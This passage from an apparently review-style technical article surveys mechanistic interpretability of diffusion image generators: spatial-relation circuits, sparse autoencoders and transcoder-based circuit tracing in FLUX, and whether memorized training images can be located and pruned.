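The same search found no clear relation head in the T5 models. The researchers then hid one text token at a time from the cross-attention layers. Hiding the relation word or a colour word had little effect. Hiding the first shape word reduced relation accuracy by 15 percent, and hiding the second reduced shape, colour-matching and relation accuracy by 50 percent.

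Hiding a word at this stage does not remove its meaning, because T5's two-way attention has already spread that meaning to other tokens. In "red square is left of blue circle", the vector for "circle" also encodes that the square is to its left.

To isolate that information, Wang, Fan and Pan collected the vectors of the second shape word from many prompts and fitted each, apart from an overall mean and an error term, as a sum:

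$$V^* \approx V_{\text{shape 2}} + V_{\text{colour 2}} + V_{\text{shape 1}} + V_{\text{relation}}$$

Each term is the same for all prompts that share that property. In T5's output, the relation uniquely explained about 12 percent of the variance and the shape 37.5 percent. PixArt passes T5's vectors through a small trained network before cross-attention. After this step, the relation's share rose to 21 percent and the shape's fell to 15 percent, which suggests that the model learned to amplify the spatial information during training.

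The weight test did find relation heads when the relation vector $V_{\text{relation}}$ replaced a word's embedding. The clearest was head 7 of layer 3, which produced a ramp across the canvas for each relation. The first search had missed this head because it tested for attention to the relation word.

The researchers could also move the shapes by editing this one token. For the prompt "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", they subtracted the "lower left" vector from the embedding of "square" and added three times the "lower right" vector. The circle moved to the lower right, and the shapes and colours stayed the same. Because they tripled the added vector, this edit shows that the vector can control placement, but the masking results are better evidence of how much it contributes in ordinary use.

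Wang's earlier *Poster at NEMI 2025 Workshop on Circuit underlying relational object generation* (August 2025) reported a relation head in models with position-coded random embeddings but not in those with T5, and suggested that contextual embeddings might hinder the model from learning one. The later work found relation heads with T5 too, but they read a different token. The poster also reported that T5 models learned relations much less reliably, and the 2026 results still show signs of this. One 12-layer T5 model, trained with a penalty on large weights, reached only 3 percent, although a six-layer model trained the same way reached 85 percent.

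### What one extra word does

Adding "the" before the second shape in a caption doesn't change the caption's meaning, but it lowered the T5 model's relation accuracy from 81 to 50 percent. The model still drew the right shapes. Among pictures with the right objects, the share that also had the right relation fell from 99 to 56 percent. The model with position-coded random embeddings was unaffected.

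In the circuit, this happens because the extra word changes T5's vector for the second shape, and the change partly overlaps with the directions that represent spatial relations. The model treats the overlap as a spatial instruction. Without "the", the average horizontal offset between the shapes over all eight relations was near zero, as expected. With "the" added, the first shape was on average 34 pixels to the left of the second, in a picture 128 pixels wide. In the relation head, the cosine with the correct ramp went from −0.98 to 0.45. The original value was correctly negative because the head reads the second shape's token, and the second shape belongs in the patches on the far side from the first.

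Wang, Fan and Pan attribute the fragility to fusion, in which the object and the relation share one token. Their results with CLIP make this doubtful. A six-layer model with CLIP also depended mostly on the second shape word and hardly at all on the relation word, but adding "the" only changed its relation accuracy from 81 to 82 percent. Fusion makes a model vulnerable to whatever the encoder does to that token, but the damage seems to depend on the encoder. The training captions never put "the" directly before a shape, so a T5 model trained on more varied sentences might learn to ignore it.

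### Equal accuracy, different circuits

The two 12-layer models have denoising networks with the same architecture and learned from the same pictures, but one reads the relation from "left" and the other from "circle". This difference would not show in their scores on captions worded like the training data. A claim about where such a model processes spatial relations therefore has to specify the text encoder, and a circuit found in one model may not exist in another that performs equally well.

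This affects the block rankings for PixArt-α, which also uses T5. The same procedure applied to "left" in the small T5 model would rank blocks by a word that the model mostly does not need. An artist's name may be different, because T5 cannot as easily transfer everything about Van Gogh to a neighbouring word, but this would need testing.

*Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports something similar outside image generation, in how models match a colour to a shape listed in their context. Text-only models use the items' positions in the list. They find the colour's position at one token and the shape's position at another, and never join the two attributes. Models trained on images copy the colour into the shape's token, which links the two explicitly.

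### A six-layer model with T5

In *A Two-Stage Cross-Attention Circuit for Spatial-Relation Binding in Small Diffusion Transformers*, Li and Wang return to the T5 case with a six-layer model that has 36 cross-attention heads. Binxu Wang is an author of both studies. They identify head 0 of layer 0 and head 2 of layer 1 as the two that direct shapes to their places. Zeroing the first head's output lowered spatial accuracy from 0.84 to 0.35. Removing both heads lowered it by 64 percentage points, to about 0.20, not far above chance.

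Removing both heads did 8.6 points more damage than the sum of their separate effects, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 15.7. Removing the layer 1 head alone does only about 7 points of damage, but the head matters more once the main head is missing, so it probably acts partly as a backup, like the backup name movers in GPT-2. No other tested head interacted with the main head by more than 1.3 points.

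The heads' alignment with spatial directions rose rapidly between epochs 750 and 1,000. Accuracy rose about 200 epochs later, so this alignment in the weights was an early sign of the ability.

Li and Wang also describe a later stage, spread across layer 2, that connects objects to their colours and shapes. Removing it alone had almost no effect, but removing it together with layer 0 damaged colour and shape far more than expected from the effects of removing each separately. They point out that a test of spatial accuracy alone would have missed this.

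This result is odd if layer 2 is the second stage in a sequence. If the model needed layer 2 to draw the right objects, removing it alone should do harm, as removing the object head did in the model with random embeddings. Damage that appears only when both layers are missing is the OR arrangement, which suggests that layers 0 and 2 can each do some of the same work. The evidence for two placement heads is much stronger than the evidence for a separate second stage.

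The two studies seem to disagree about which word gives a T5 model the relation. Li and Wang report that the heads' QK circuits turn "each relation token" into a directional pattern, whereas the earlier study found that the relation word hardly mattered and that the second shape word carried the information.

Both could be right, because T5 spreads the relation over several tokens, and a head that responds to a spatial direction should respond to it in any token that contains it. Computing the pattern for the relation word shows what the head would do if it attended to that word, while hiding the word shows whether the model depends on it. The models may also differ, since the clearest T5 head in the earlier study was in layer 3 of a 12-layer network. Hiding the relation word from the six-layer model would help settle the question.

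Accounts differ less on the number of stages. The project page for *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* shows a relation head followed by an object head for both encoders. The T5 circuit differs mainly in the token the relation head reads. Li and Wang's pair of early heads also resembles the pair in layer 0 of the six-layer CLIP model, which controlled placement. Removing both of those layer-0 heads left the shapes in random relations.

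### From three shapes to real prompts

The small models are good evidence of what a diffusion transformer can learn, but much weaker evidence of what large ones have learned. They were trained on only three shapes, two colours and a few sentence patterns. The model with the tidiest circuit is also the least realistic, because it uses random embeddings and no common image generator does. In FLUX, joint attention could also move the relation from one text token to another inside the denoising network. Mazur and colleagues, who trace features in FLUX, consider attention maps a limited view of how its tokens interact.

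The importance of the text encoder has some support at full scale. Zhang and Fu (2025), in *CoMPaSS*, improved spatial relations in four open image generators, including UNets and joint-attention models. Part of their method was a module called Token Encoding Ordering, meant to compensate for weaknesses in the text encoders. Scores on the position part of GenEval rose by a relative 131 percent. This is consistent with the small model's failure without position codes, but the method also used specially selected training data, so the gain can't be credited to the module alone.

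Wang, Fan and Pan tried their tools on one pretrained model, PixArt-Sigma, with limited success. The model achieved nontrivial accuracy for only 8 of 30 pairs of objects, so it had little spatial ability to explain. When they hid tokens in its best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", they found that the spatial information was mostly in the relation word, with some in the nouns. This is closer to the circuit in the random-embedding model than to those in the small T5 models, even though PixArt-Sigma uses T5.

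The weight test identified three candidate heads in PixArt-Sigma, but the study did not test whether the dog still appeared on the left with those heads removed. It also left SDXL for later work, partly because SDXL's UNet has no explicit position vectors from which to compute the map.

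## Tracing features through a large diffusion transformer

The small models used only a few attention heads to place two shapes, so researchers could describe the circuit head by head. This is much harder in a full-sized generator. In Stable Diffusion, Van Gogh's style comes from parts of heads throughout the network, and those heads also process every other prompt. A single vector can also encode several properties at once, as T5's vector for "circle" encoded both a shape and its position. Since 2024, many researchers have therefore studied learned features instead of layers and heads.

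### Sparse autoencoders in diffusion models

Sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic had used on a language model in 2023, write an activation vector $x$ as a sum over a learned dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_i z_i\, f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i$ is its activation, which is zero for nearly all features on any one input. Ideally, each feature has a recognizable meaning, such as red surfaces or cat eyes.

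Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained such dictionaries on SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can make a picture in one step. They used four of the 11 UNet blocks that contain cross-attention and decomposed what each adds to its input. To test the features, they generated two pictures from the same noise, for instance of a pig and a bunny, and moved features from the pig's run into the bunny's. In eight of nine kinds of edit, moving features brought the picture closer to the prompt they came from than moving single neurons or whole activation vectors did, for the same amount of change to the picture.

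The blocks also seemed to specialize. Edits to colour, material, background and style drew mostly on features from one upsampling block, and most other edits drew on the block before it. Surkov and colleagues counted how often their ranking selected each block's features, which doesn't measure how much those features affect the image. For example, the ranking rarely selected features from the downsampling block, although adding them by hand could change a picture considerably.

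Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, used a dictionary to remove concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained it on activations from all 50 denoising steps and scored each feature by

$$\frac{\mu_i^{c}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{c}} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{other}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{other}}}$$

where $\mu_i^c$ is the feature's average activation on prompts with the concept and $\mu_i^{\text{other}}$ its average on prompts without it. A feature that makes up 5 percent of all activation on cartoons and 0.1 percent elsewhere scores 0.049. During generation, they multiplied the activations of the highest-scoring features by a negative number. The method needs a block to work on, and they chose one for styles and another for objects by testing which worked best.

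Activations change a great deal between the first denoising step and the last, so later dictionaries account for time. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) rescales and shifts the dictionary's input by amounts that depend on the noise level. In PixArt's 28 blocks, this raised the average cosine similarity between real and reconstructed activations on new data only slightly, from 0.935 to 0.944.

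In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained one dictionary for four blocks of SDXL and all 50 denoising steps. They found that the activity associated with a concept moves from the downsampling block towards later blocks as denoising proceeds. A search that changes a layer at every step, as LocoGen does, can't detect this shift. The features in different blocks were not found independently, though, because the training penalized differences between the blocks' average activations.

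*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* instead gives each feature a trajectory over the whole generation. It uses a linear model to predict each activation from the previous one and trains the dictionary mainly on what the prediction misses. To test this method, the researchers switched the prompt at one of four known steps during generation, then tried to identify the step from the five features that changed most. They were right 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent, no better than guessing, when they used a dictionary trained on the raw activations.

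These methods can find where and when a feature is active, and steering can show that it affects the picture, but they do not show which earlier features activated it. Suppose one dictionary describes the input to an MLP layer and another describes the output. An input feature affects an output feature through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so its effect depends on everything else in the input. Surkov and colleagues acknowledged that larger models would need methods for connecting components and denoising steps.

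### Transcoders for FLUX

In June 2026, Mazur and colleagues extended circuit tracing from language models to FLUX.1[schnell]. They trained 32 transcoders to stand in for MLP layers, one for the text stream and one for the image stream in each of the first 16 double-stream blocks. Each transcoder has 49,152 features, while the residual stream has a width of 3,072.

The transcoders use the same kind of time conditioning as Huang and colleagues. For an MLP input $x$ at noise level $t$, the transcoder computes

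$$x' = x \odot (1 + s(t)) + r(t), \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x' + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $s$ and $r$ are learned functions of the noise level and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. When Mazur and colleagues retrained four of the transcoders without this conditioning, the image side hardly changed. On the text side, the error roughly doubled in one block, and in another the transcoder needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features for similar accuracy.

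By the end of training, the transcoders failed to explain 4 to 30 percent of the variance in the image stream's MLP outputs, but only about 1 percent or less in the text stream's. The text figure may understate the error on words, because most of the text vectors came from padding, which may be easier to reconstruct. In a direct comparison, transcoders were about as accurate as sparse autoencoders with the same number of active features, or slightly better.

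With all 32 MLP layers replaced at once, the final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals. The pictures kept their composition and style but differed in fine detail. As in language models, the replacements are too inaccurate to explain a particular output, so the tracing adds their errors back.

### Tracing one feature backwards

The researcher chooses a prompt, a denoising step and a target feature at one position, such as a cat feature at a patch where a cat is forming. The researcher then holds the attention weights, normalization factors and transcoder errors at their values from one ordinary run, as in Ameisen and colleagues' local replacement models. Elhage and colleagues also froze attention in their 2021 work on small language models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar method to Gemma 3, which takes images and text as input.

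With these values and the gates fixed, everything between one active feature and the next is linear. Let $h^*$ be the target's input before ReLU, and let $g$ be the gradient of $h^*$ with respect to the residual stream just after the source feature's block. If the source has activation $z$ and writes in direction $f$, and its MLP layer has the gate $\alpha$, its contribution is

$$A = z\,\big[(\alpha \odot g) \cdot f\big]$$

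In a two-dimensional example, the activation is 3, the gate is $(2, 1)$, the gradient is $(0.5, -1)$ and the direction is $(0.6, -0.8)$. The gated gradient is then $(1, -1)$, its dot product with the direction is 1.4, and the contribution is $3 \times 1.4 = 4.2$.

The bracketed term is a virtual weight. Unlike the virtual weights in the 2021 framework, it includes the frozen attention weights, so it holds only for one prompt and one denoising step. Joint attention mixes the text and image streams, so the same formula gives the edges between text features and image features in both directions.

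As in the language-model graphs, the contributions add up exactly to $h^*$, apart from a constant. Mazur and colleagues decompose $h^*$ rather than the activation after ReLU, so a graph can also show what is keeping an inactive feature off.

One backward pass gives every edge into one feature. Tracing every source, and then each of their sources, would take far too long, so the procedure repeatedly picks the 50 features with the largest estimated influence on the target and traces those. It stops after 1,000 passes, which takes about 40 minutes on one H100 graphics processor. It treats features it has found but not traced as "truncation errors", so most of their contribution stays in the total.

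The resulting graph for an image feature typically has about 10,000 nodes, because each feature has a separate node at every position. Summing each feature's contributions over positions reduces this to about 900 nodes, but can hide a feature that contributes positively to the target at some positions and negatively at others. Pruning then keeps the nodes that account for 80 percent of the influence in each stream, along with all the error nodes, which leaves a median of 310 nodes and about 16,000 edges. This is still too much to read in full, so the researchers looked at 50 to 100 nodes per graph and grouped similar features.

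To check the graphs against the real model, the researchers removed single features from the original FLUX and measured the change in other features. Across 86 graphs, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets. Ameisen and colleagues reported 0.72 in a similar test on a language model. The FLUX test compared only the sizes of effects, so it doesn't confirm whether one feature helps or suppresses another.

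### The shift from text to image

Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features, each on its own prompt, at all four denoising steps of FLUX.1[schnell]. The share of attribution in the graphs that came from the text stream fell from 89.9 percent at the first step to 5.4 percent at the last. Edges between the text and image streams fell from 14.9 to 2.0 percent of all edges.

The researchers repeated the analysis on FLUX.1[dev] (50 steps) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium (40 steps), using steps with similar noise levels. The table gives the text stream's share of attribution in percent.

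| Noise level | FLUX.1[schnell] | FLUX.1[dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure noise) | 89.9 | 77.9 | 91.5 |
| About 0.75 | 28.6 | 19.6 | 69.0 |
| About 0.5 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 56.2 |
| About 0.25 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 36.1 |

The high starting share is unsurprising, since the image stream contains only noise at the first step. The decline fits earlier evidence that image generators rely on their prompts mainly at the start. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the text stream keeps much more of its influence. At the lowest noise level, about half of that influence comes from the text embeddings without passing through any traced feature.

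The late graphs may also make the prompt look less important than it is. Each graph covers one step and treats the partly denoised latent as a raw input. If the word "cat" shaped that latent at the first step, the word's influence still appears to come from the latent in the last graph.

An intervention on the text features for "cat" supports the overall pattern. The researchers multiplied these features' activations by −30 in either the first two steps or the last two, on 12 prompts with three seeds each. The early intervention removed the cat from 72.2 percent of the pictures, and the late one removed it from none. Multiplying by −30 is much stronger than ablation because it writes the opposite of the feature at 30 times its normal strength, so the result shows when these features can control the object, but not how much they contribute in an ordinary run.

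### Suppression, context and position

Some edges in the graphs are negative. In the graph for a cat feature in the image stream, a text feature most active on the word "dog" had many negative edges, so Mazur and colleagues suspected that the text feature keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. They tested this on 36 images generated from dog prompts.

Multiplying the dog features by −60 removed the dog 29 times but produced a cat only once. Inverting the suspected suppressor at the same strength never produced a cat. Inverting both, at −20 for the dog features and −30 for the suppressor, turned the dog into a cat in 36.1 percent of cases. The suppressor probably contributes, but the strengths also differed between these tests. A control that inverts the dog features alone at −20 is missing, and it matters because −60 might damage the picture too much for a cat to appear.

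A second experiment separated text features for a baseball bat from features for its associations, and suppressed each set by multiplying its features by −15. One set of five features was active on the words "baseball bat". The other set, taken from the graph, was associated with words such as "batter" and "glove". Blind annotators judged 48 pictures for each condition. Suppressing the associated features left a bat-shaped object that was no longer recognizable as a baseball bat, such as a plain wooden stick, in 87.5 percent of pictures. Suppressing the features for the words themselves did this in 27.1 percent, and more often replaced or removed the object.

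When a vision-language model judged the same pictures, the first figure was only 37.5 percent, because the model still labeled many of the sticks as bats. The same set of features still had the larger effect, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the judge.

FLUX also has text features for "left" and "right", similar to the relation heads in the small models. When the prompt asks for a red house on the left, with a blue car on the other side, the graph for redness in the image contains the "left" features. When the two objects are swapped in the prompt, it contains the "right" features. Each set is active on the whole phrase about the red object, including the object's name. This fits the finding that T5, which FLUX uses, spreads a spatial relation over several tokens.

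Multiplying the "right" features by 10 and the "left" features by −10 put the red object in the right half of the picture in 68 of 80 generations. At three times that strength, 59 of the 80 pictures were too degraded to recognize.

Other interventions mostly failed. For prompts such as "a room without a cat", the text stream had features for emptiness, but amplifying them raised the share of pictures without a cat from 8.75 to only 12.5 percent. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat every time. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the information about emptiness in the text stream doesn't reach the image. A simpler explanation is that it does reach the image, but the word "cat" has a stronger effect.

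### Overriding a default colour

FLUX often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. Mazur and colleagues traced an image feature for redness in block 10 and found that text features associated with red things, active on the words "stop sign", increased it, while text features for white reduced it. They first tested prompts for a white stop sign, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate, with 30 seeds each. Suppressing the red image feature alone gave the requested colour in a minority of pictures. Suppressing it together with three of the text features associated with red things gave the requested colour for 26 to 30 of the 30 seeds on each prompt.

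Four features might beat one simply because there are more of them. The researchers therefore ran a second comparison with a fixed budget of four, always including the original red feature. They chose its three companions from text features in the first eight blocks, in one of four ways:

- the features most active on the prompt's words;
- the features whose activity differed most from that on a neutral prompt;
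- the features most often active together with the red feature over 48 prompts;
- the three associated features from the attribution graph, fixed before the comparison.

Only the last choice requires tracing. The experiment used eight prompts with 30 seeds each and multiplied every chosen feature by −80. One annotator labelled the pictures without knowing which method had produced them. The results are percentages of 240 pictures.

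| Companions of the red feature | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention at all | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| None, red feature only | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Most often active together | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

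The graph's features produced the requested colour most often, but their lead of 5.4 points over co-activation was not statistically significant. Their advantage in preserving objects was clearer, as they destroyed 13.8 percent compared with 21.7 percent. The difference measured with the vision-language model was only 2.5 points, which was also not significant.

Using the graph's features destroyed about 33 objects, nearly all from a single prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate", which failed on all 30 seeds. The other seven prompts together had about three failures. With only eight prompts, the average depends heavily on which ones are chosen, and a second object like the strawberry could have erased the advantage over co-activation.

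The comparison also favours the graph because three of the eight prompts came from the first test, where the researchers had already seen these companions succeed. The five new prompts are better evidence that the choice generalizes.

The replications on other models strengthen the case for tracing. The researchers found new features in each model and used the same prompts and seeds. This time they used only the vision-language model to judge the results, and the table covers the cases in which it classified the original picture as red.

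| Model | Pictures | Requested colour: graph | Requested colour: co-activation | Destroyed: graph | Destroyed: co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | 111 | 79.3 | 72.1 | 13.5 | 18.0 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | 83 | 81.9 | 62.7 | 7.2 | 31.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 99 | 65.7 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 57.6 |

In FLUX.1[dev], features chosen from the graph were clearly better on both measures. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, they were also better than those chosen by co-activation, but they still destroyed a third of the objects. Choosing features from a graph therefore seems to help, though on the original model, counting which features are active together did nearly as well with much less computation.

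### What the graphs leave out

A graph explains the input to one feature at one position and one denoising step, and often only part of that input. For image features, other features account for 46 percent of the input on average, error nodes for 30 percent, and the raw inputs for 12 percent. Thresholds and pruning remove the rest. Graphs for text features are more complete, with other features accounting for 84 percent.

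As in language models, a graph built with frozen attention can show that "stop sign" contributes redness to a patch, but not why the patch attended to those words. If FLUX has a counterpart of the small models' relation head, the graph would not show what determines where that head attends.

The tracing also stops after 16 of FLUX's 57 blocks, leaving out the last three double-stream blocks and all 38 single-stream blocks. Mazur and colleagues did not have the computing power to train transcoders for the single-stream blocks. They judge their interventions by the finished pictures, after the changes have passed through the later blocks. A successful intervention therefore shows that a feature affects the picture, but most of the route from the feature to the pixels remains unexplained.

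At the input end, the graphs take the output of T5, FLUX's text encoder, as given. The features that link "stop sign" to red are in FLUX's text stream, but T5's vectors for those words may already contain the association. In that case FLUX would only be passing it on, and suppressing the features would remove the red just as effectively.

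## Whether memorized images have a location

Stable Diffusion 1.4 can reproduce some of its training images. Given the caption of such an image, it generates nearly the same picture whatever noise it starts from. These images usually had many duplicates in the training data. Reproducing a particular photograph of a stop sign is different from knowing what a stop sign looks like. It is also different from knowing a style or a character, which the model learns from many training images and can use in any number of new ones.

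Memorized images are a better test of locality than artistic styles. Van Gogh's style combines colours, brushstrokes and subjects, so finding it in many places might mean only that its parts have different locations. There is also no clear line between a weak Van Gogh style and none at all. Copying is easier to measure. Researchers use SSCD, a network designed to detect copied images, and usually count a similarity above 0.7 as a copy. The aim of removal is also clear, since a model should be able to lose a memorized photograph of a car and still draw cars.

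The two kinds of knowledge overlap. Most experiments use 500 captions that Webster identified in 2023, but only 112 of them produce verbatim copies. The others produce template copies, which repeat part of a training image and vary the rest. Di, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found that a single caption could produce copies of up to 17 different training images, often on one theme, such as a flooring company's product photographs. Verbatim copies are therefore the better test of whether a memorized image has a location.

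### Pruning the neurons that trigger a copy

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked for memorized images in the value layers of Stable Diffusion's cross-attention. A neuron here is one coordinate of the value vector that a layer computes from each text token. Their method, NeMo, works on one caption at a time:

1. It measures copying from a single denoising step. A memorized caption pushes different starting noises towards the same picture, so the network's first predictions resemble one another more than usual.
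2. It looks for neurons with unusual activations. If a neuron's average activation is $a$ on this caption, and has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over ordinary captions, its score is $z = (a-\mu)/\sigma$. NeMo switches off neurons with $|z|$ above 5 and lowers this threshold until the copying stops. If necessary, it also adds the most active neurons in each layer.
3. It switches the neurons back on, first by layer and then one by one, and keeps off only those whose return restores the copying.

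*How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why one step can be enough. Under idealized assumptions, if the training loss on an image and its caption is low enough, the network's estimate of the clean image matches the training image from the first step.

NeMo selected a median of four neurons for verbatim copies, though one was enough for 28 captions. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the median similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80.

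A single-neuron result from NeMo shows that disabling that neuron interrupts copying, but copying may also need many other neurons. Suppose copying requires both neuron A and neuron B, and NeMo has switched both off. It switches A back on, but the copying doesn't return because B is still off, so NeMo discards A. It then switches B back on, the copying returns, and NeMo reports only B.

Two neurons in the first value layer, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17 percent of the captions that made the model copy a training image verbatim. Each neuron writes along a single direction, so it can't contain the details of many different pictures. Hintersdorf and colleagues accept that their neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the UNet, such as its convolutional and fully connected layers, reproduce the image.

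### Pruning weights in the feed-forward layers

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, searched the second matrix of each feed-forward layer instead. They adapted Wanda, a method for pruning language models. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to output $i$, and $H_j$ lists that neuron's activations on a set of memorized captions, the weight's score is

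$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert H_j \rVert_2$$

A weight of −0.5 from a neuron whose activations have length 4 scores 0.5 × 4 = 2. The method takes the highest-scoring 1 percent of weights in each row and sets to zero those that score higher than they do on an empty prompt.

Weights selected from only ten captions also reduced copying for the rest of the 500. Different sets of ten captions selected much the same weights, and Chavhan and colleagues concluded that memorization lies in one small region of the model that all the memorized images share. Another possible explanation is that some of these weights respond to any text, since the comparison was with an empty prompt. Comparing memorized captions with ordinary ones would distinguish between these explanations.

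The two studies support different kinds of locality. NeMo finds a few neurons for each memorized image, whereas the Wanda-based method finds one set of weights for all of them. A shared set could easily be part of a general copying mechanism that doesn't store any particular image.

### Pruned images that come back

Both methods leave some copying even with ordinary captions. Di and colleagues tested these two methods along with others and found that most removed over 90 percent of verbatim copies, but copies of the foreground often remained.

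In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pruned models could still produce the images from other inputs. Five of the six researchers had worked on NeMo. They gave the models altered text embeddings that don't correspond to any natural sentence. Finding such embeddings requires full access to the model, so the researchers present the method as a diagnostic test. The table gives the percentage of images for which at least one of ten generated pictures was a copy.

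| Model and images | From the original caption | From an altered embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned with NeMo, memorized images | 20 | 99 |
| Pruned with Wanda, memorized images | 0 | 72 |
| Unpruned, images not memorized | 0 | 0 |

The control in the last row is essential because a text embedding could in principle specify a picture that the model has never seen. An embedding in this model contains 59,136 numbers, while a compressed image contains only 16,384. With about ten times as much searching, the researchers reproduced arbitrary photographs. Recovering an image is therefore evidence of memorization only if it takes little searching. Even pictures that the model had generated itself, which should be the easiest non-memorized images to recover, took about four times the search allowed in the main test. A more detailed version of the control puts false recoveries at 2 percent instead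 of 0, which hardly changes the comparison.

### One image, many patterns of activity

Kowalczuk and colleagues then argued against locality more generally. They collected 100 altered embeddings that reproduced the same memorized image and found them scattered widely across the embedding space. Activations in the layers that NeMo and Wanda use differed about as much between these embeddings as between the captions of 100 different memorized images.

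For NeMo's layers, this adds little to the first finding, because a cross-attention value is a fixed matrix times the text vector, so scattered embeddings will almost inevitably give scattered values. Activations that are far apart can also trigger the copy for the same reason. For example, $(5, 8, 0)$ and $(5, 0, 8)$ are far apart, but the 5 they share could be the trigger.

The researchers also ran each pruning method on the different embeddings and compared the weights it selected. They measured agreement as the number of weights in both selections divided by the number in at least one. Agreement was below 0.6 in most layers for Wanda. It was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 elsewhere for NeMo, partly because layers where NeMo selects nothing count as perfect agreement. With both methods, selections for the same image agreed about as well as selections for different images.

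This is good evidence that neither method finds weights specific to an image, but weaker evidence against any locality. Two random selections of 1 percent of the weights would have an overlap of about 0.005, so even 0.3 would be large, though some overlap is automatic because every Wanda score depends partly on the size of the weight. Chavhan and colleagues had also reported overlap across different images and taken it as a sign of a shared region.

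The two methods also select different locations. NeMo selects neurons in only four of the seven value layers it searches, mostly in the first, while Wanda selects weights at every depth. However, they could not have selected the same weights, because NeMo searches only cross-attention layers and Wanda searches only feed-forward layers.

### Many routes to one image

The case against locality can be set out in six steps:

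1. If a small set of weights stored an image, removing the set would stop the model from reproducing that image from any input.
2. After pruning with NeMo or Wanda, other inputs still reproduce most of the images.
3. The pruned weights therefore do not store those images.
4. Different inputs that reproduce one image cause different activations and lead the pruning methods to different weights.
5. If the image were stored in one place, those activations and selections would agree.
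6. No small set of weights therefore stores the image.

There is good evidence that the pruned weights hold at most one of several copies of the image. In the terms used for facts in GPT, these weights control whether the image appears in response to its caption, but do not store it.

The general conclusion depends on the fifth step, which is doubtful. Suppose that 100 different patterns in the text embedding can each activate the same ten neurons in a later layer, which produce the image. NeMo would block the pattern that the caption uses and leave the other 99. Each pattern would also cause different activity in the early layers, so a method that selects weights by their activity there would select different weights each time. These results would match the published ones even though ten neurons store the image, and they would also match if the image were spread over millions of weights.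 The published results therefore show that many patterns can trigger the image, but not how the image is stored.

There is some support for compact storage. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, analysed a denoiser with one hidden layer and at least as many neurons as training images. If the images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are sufficiently different from one another, one solution that training can reach has the weights

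$$W = (r_1x_1 \;\cdots\; r_nx_n \;\; 0 \;\cdots\; 0), \qquad f(x) = W\,[W^T x]_+$$

where the $r_i$ are scale factors and $[\cdot]_+$ sets negative numbers to zero. Each image occupies the weights of one neuron. A slightly noisy copy of $x_i$ activates only that neuron, which writes $x_i$ back out. Deleting the neuron would delete the image, whatever the input.

This toy network has no text input, and other solutions divide an image among several neurons. But Zhang and colleagues also found that memorized images produce "spiky" activations, concentrated on a few neurons, in real models including Stable Diffusion 1.4. Kowalczuk and colleagues cite this work to explain why so many embeddings succeed. They say an embedding doesn't have to be exact as long as it steers the model to the image's spiky state. That explanation is more consistent with shared storage that many embeddings can reach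 than with their claim that memorization isn't local.

One of the researchers' own measurements also suggests that the routes may converge. In layers that work directly on image features, activations differed more between different memorized images than between embeddings for the same image, and this gap widened in deeper layers. The researchers consider the gap unsurprising, since different pictures must eventually produce different activations, so it doesn't settle whether the routes converge.

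Other results suggest that memorized images are stored more widely. Copying continued when Hintersdorf and colleagues switched off neurons in convolutional layers. Stronger pruning with Wanda did make images harder to recover. The share recovered was 72 percent when Wanda removed 1 percent of the weights, 32 percent when it removed 3 percent, and 1 percent when it removed 10 percent. But stronger pruning also did more damage, with FID (lower is better) rising from 14.4 in the unpruned model to 20.4 and then 37.3. Pruning equal numbers of random weights would help show whether Wanda was removing the images or just breaking the generator.

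A more decisive test would be to look for weights whose removal blocks every known way of generating one memorized image while leaving other memorized images recoverable. Neither side has reported finding such weights.

The comparisons of embeddings, activations and selected weights all come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the comparisons within a single image were done for only one image. In a small replication of the recovery result on Stable Diffusion 2.0, altered embeddings recovered all 32 images after NeMo and 53 percent of them after Wanda. Researchers lack a comparable set of memorized captions for newer models, whose developers removed more duplicates from the training data. Di and colleagues saw little copying when they gave the 500 captions to Stable Diffusion 3, but that model may have memorized different images.

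### Fine-tuning the whole model

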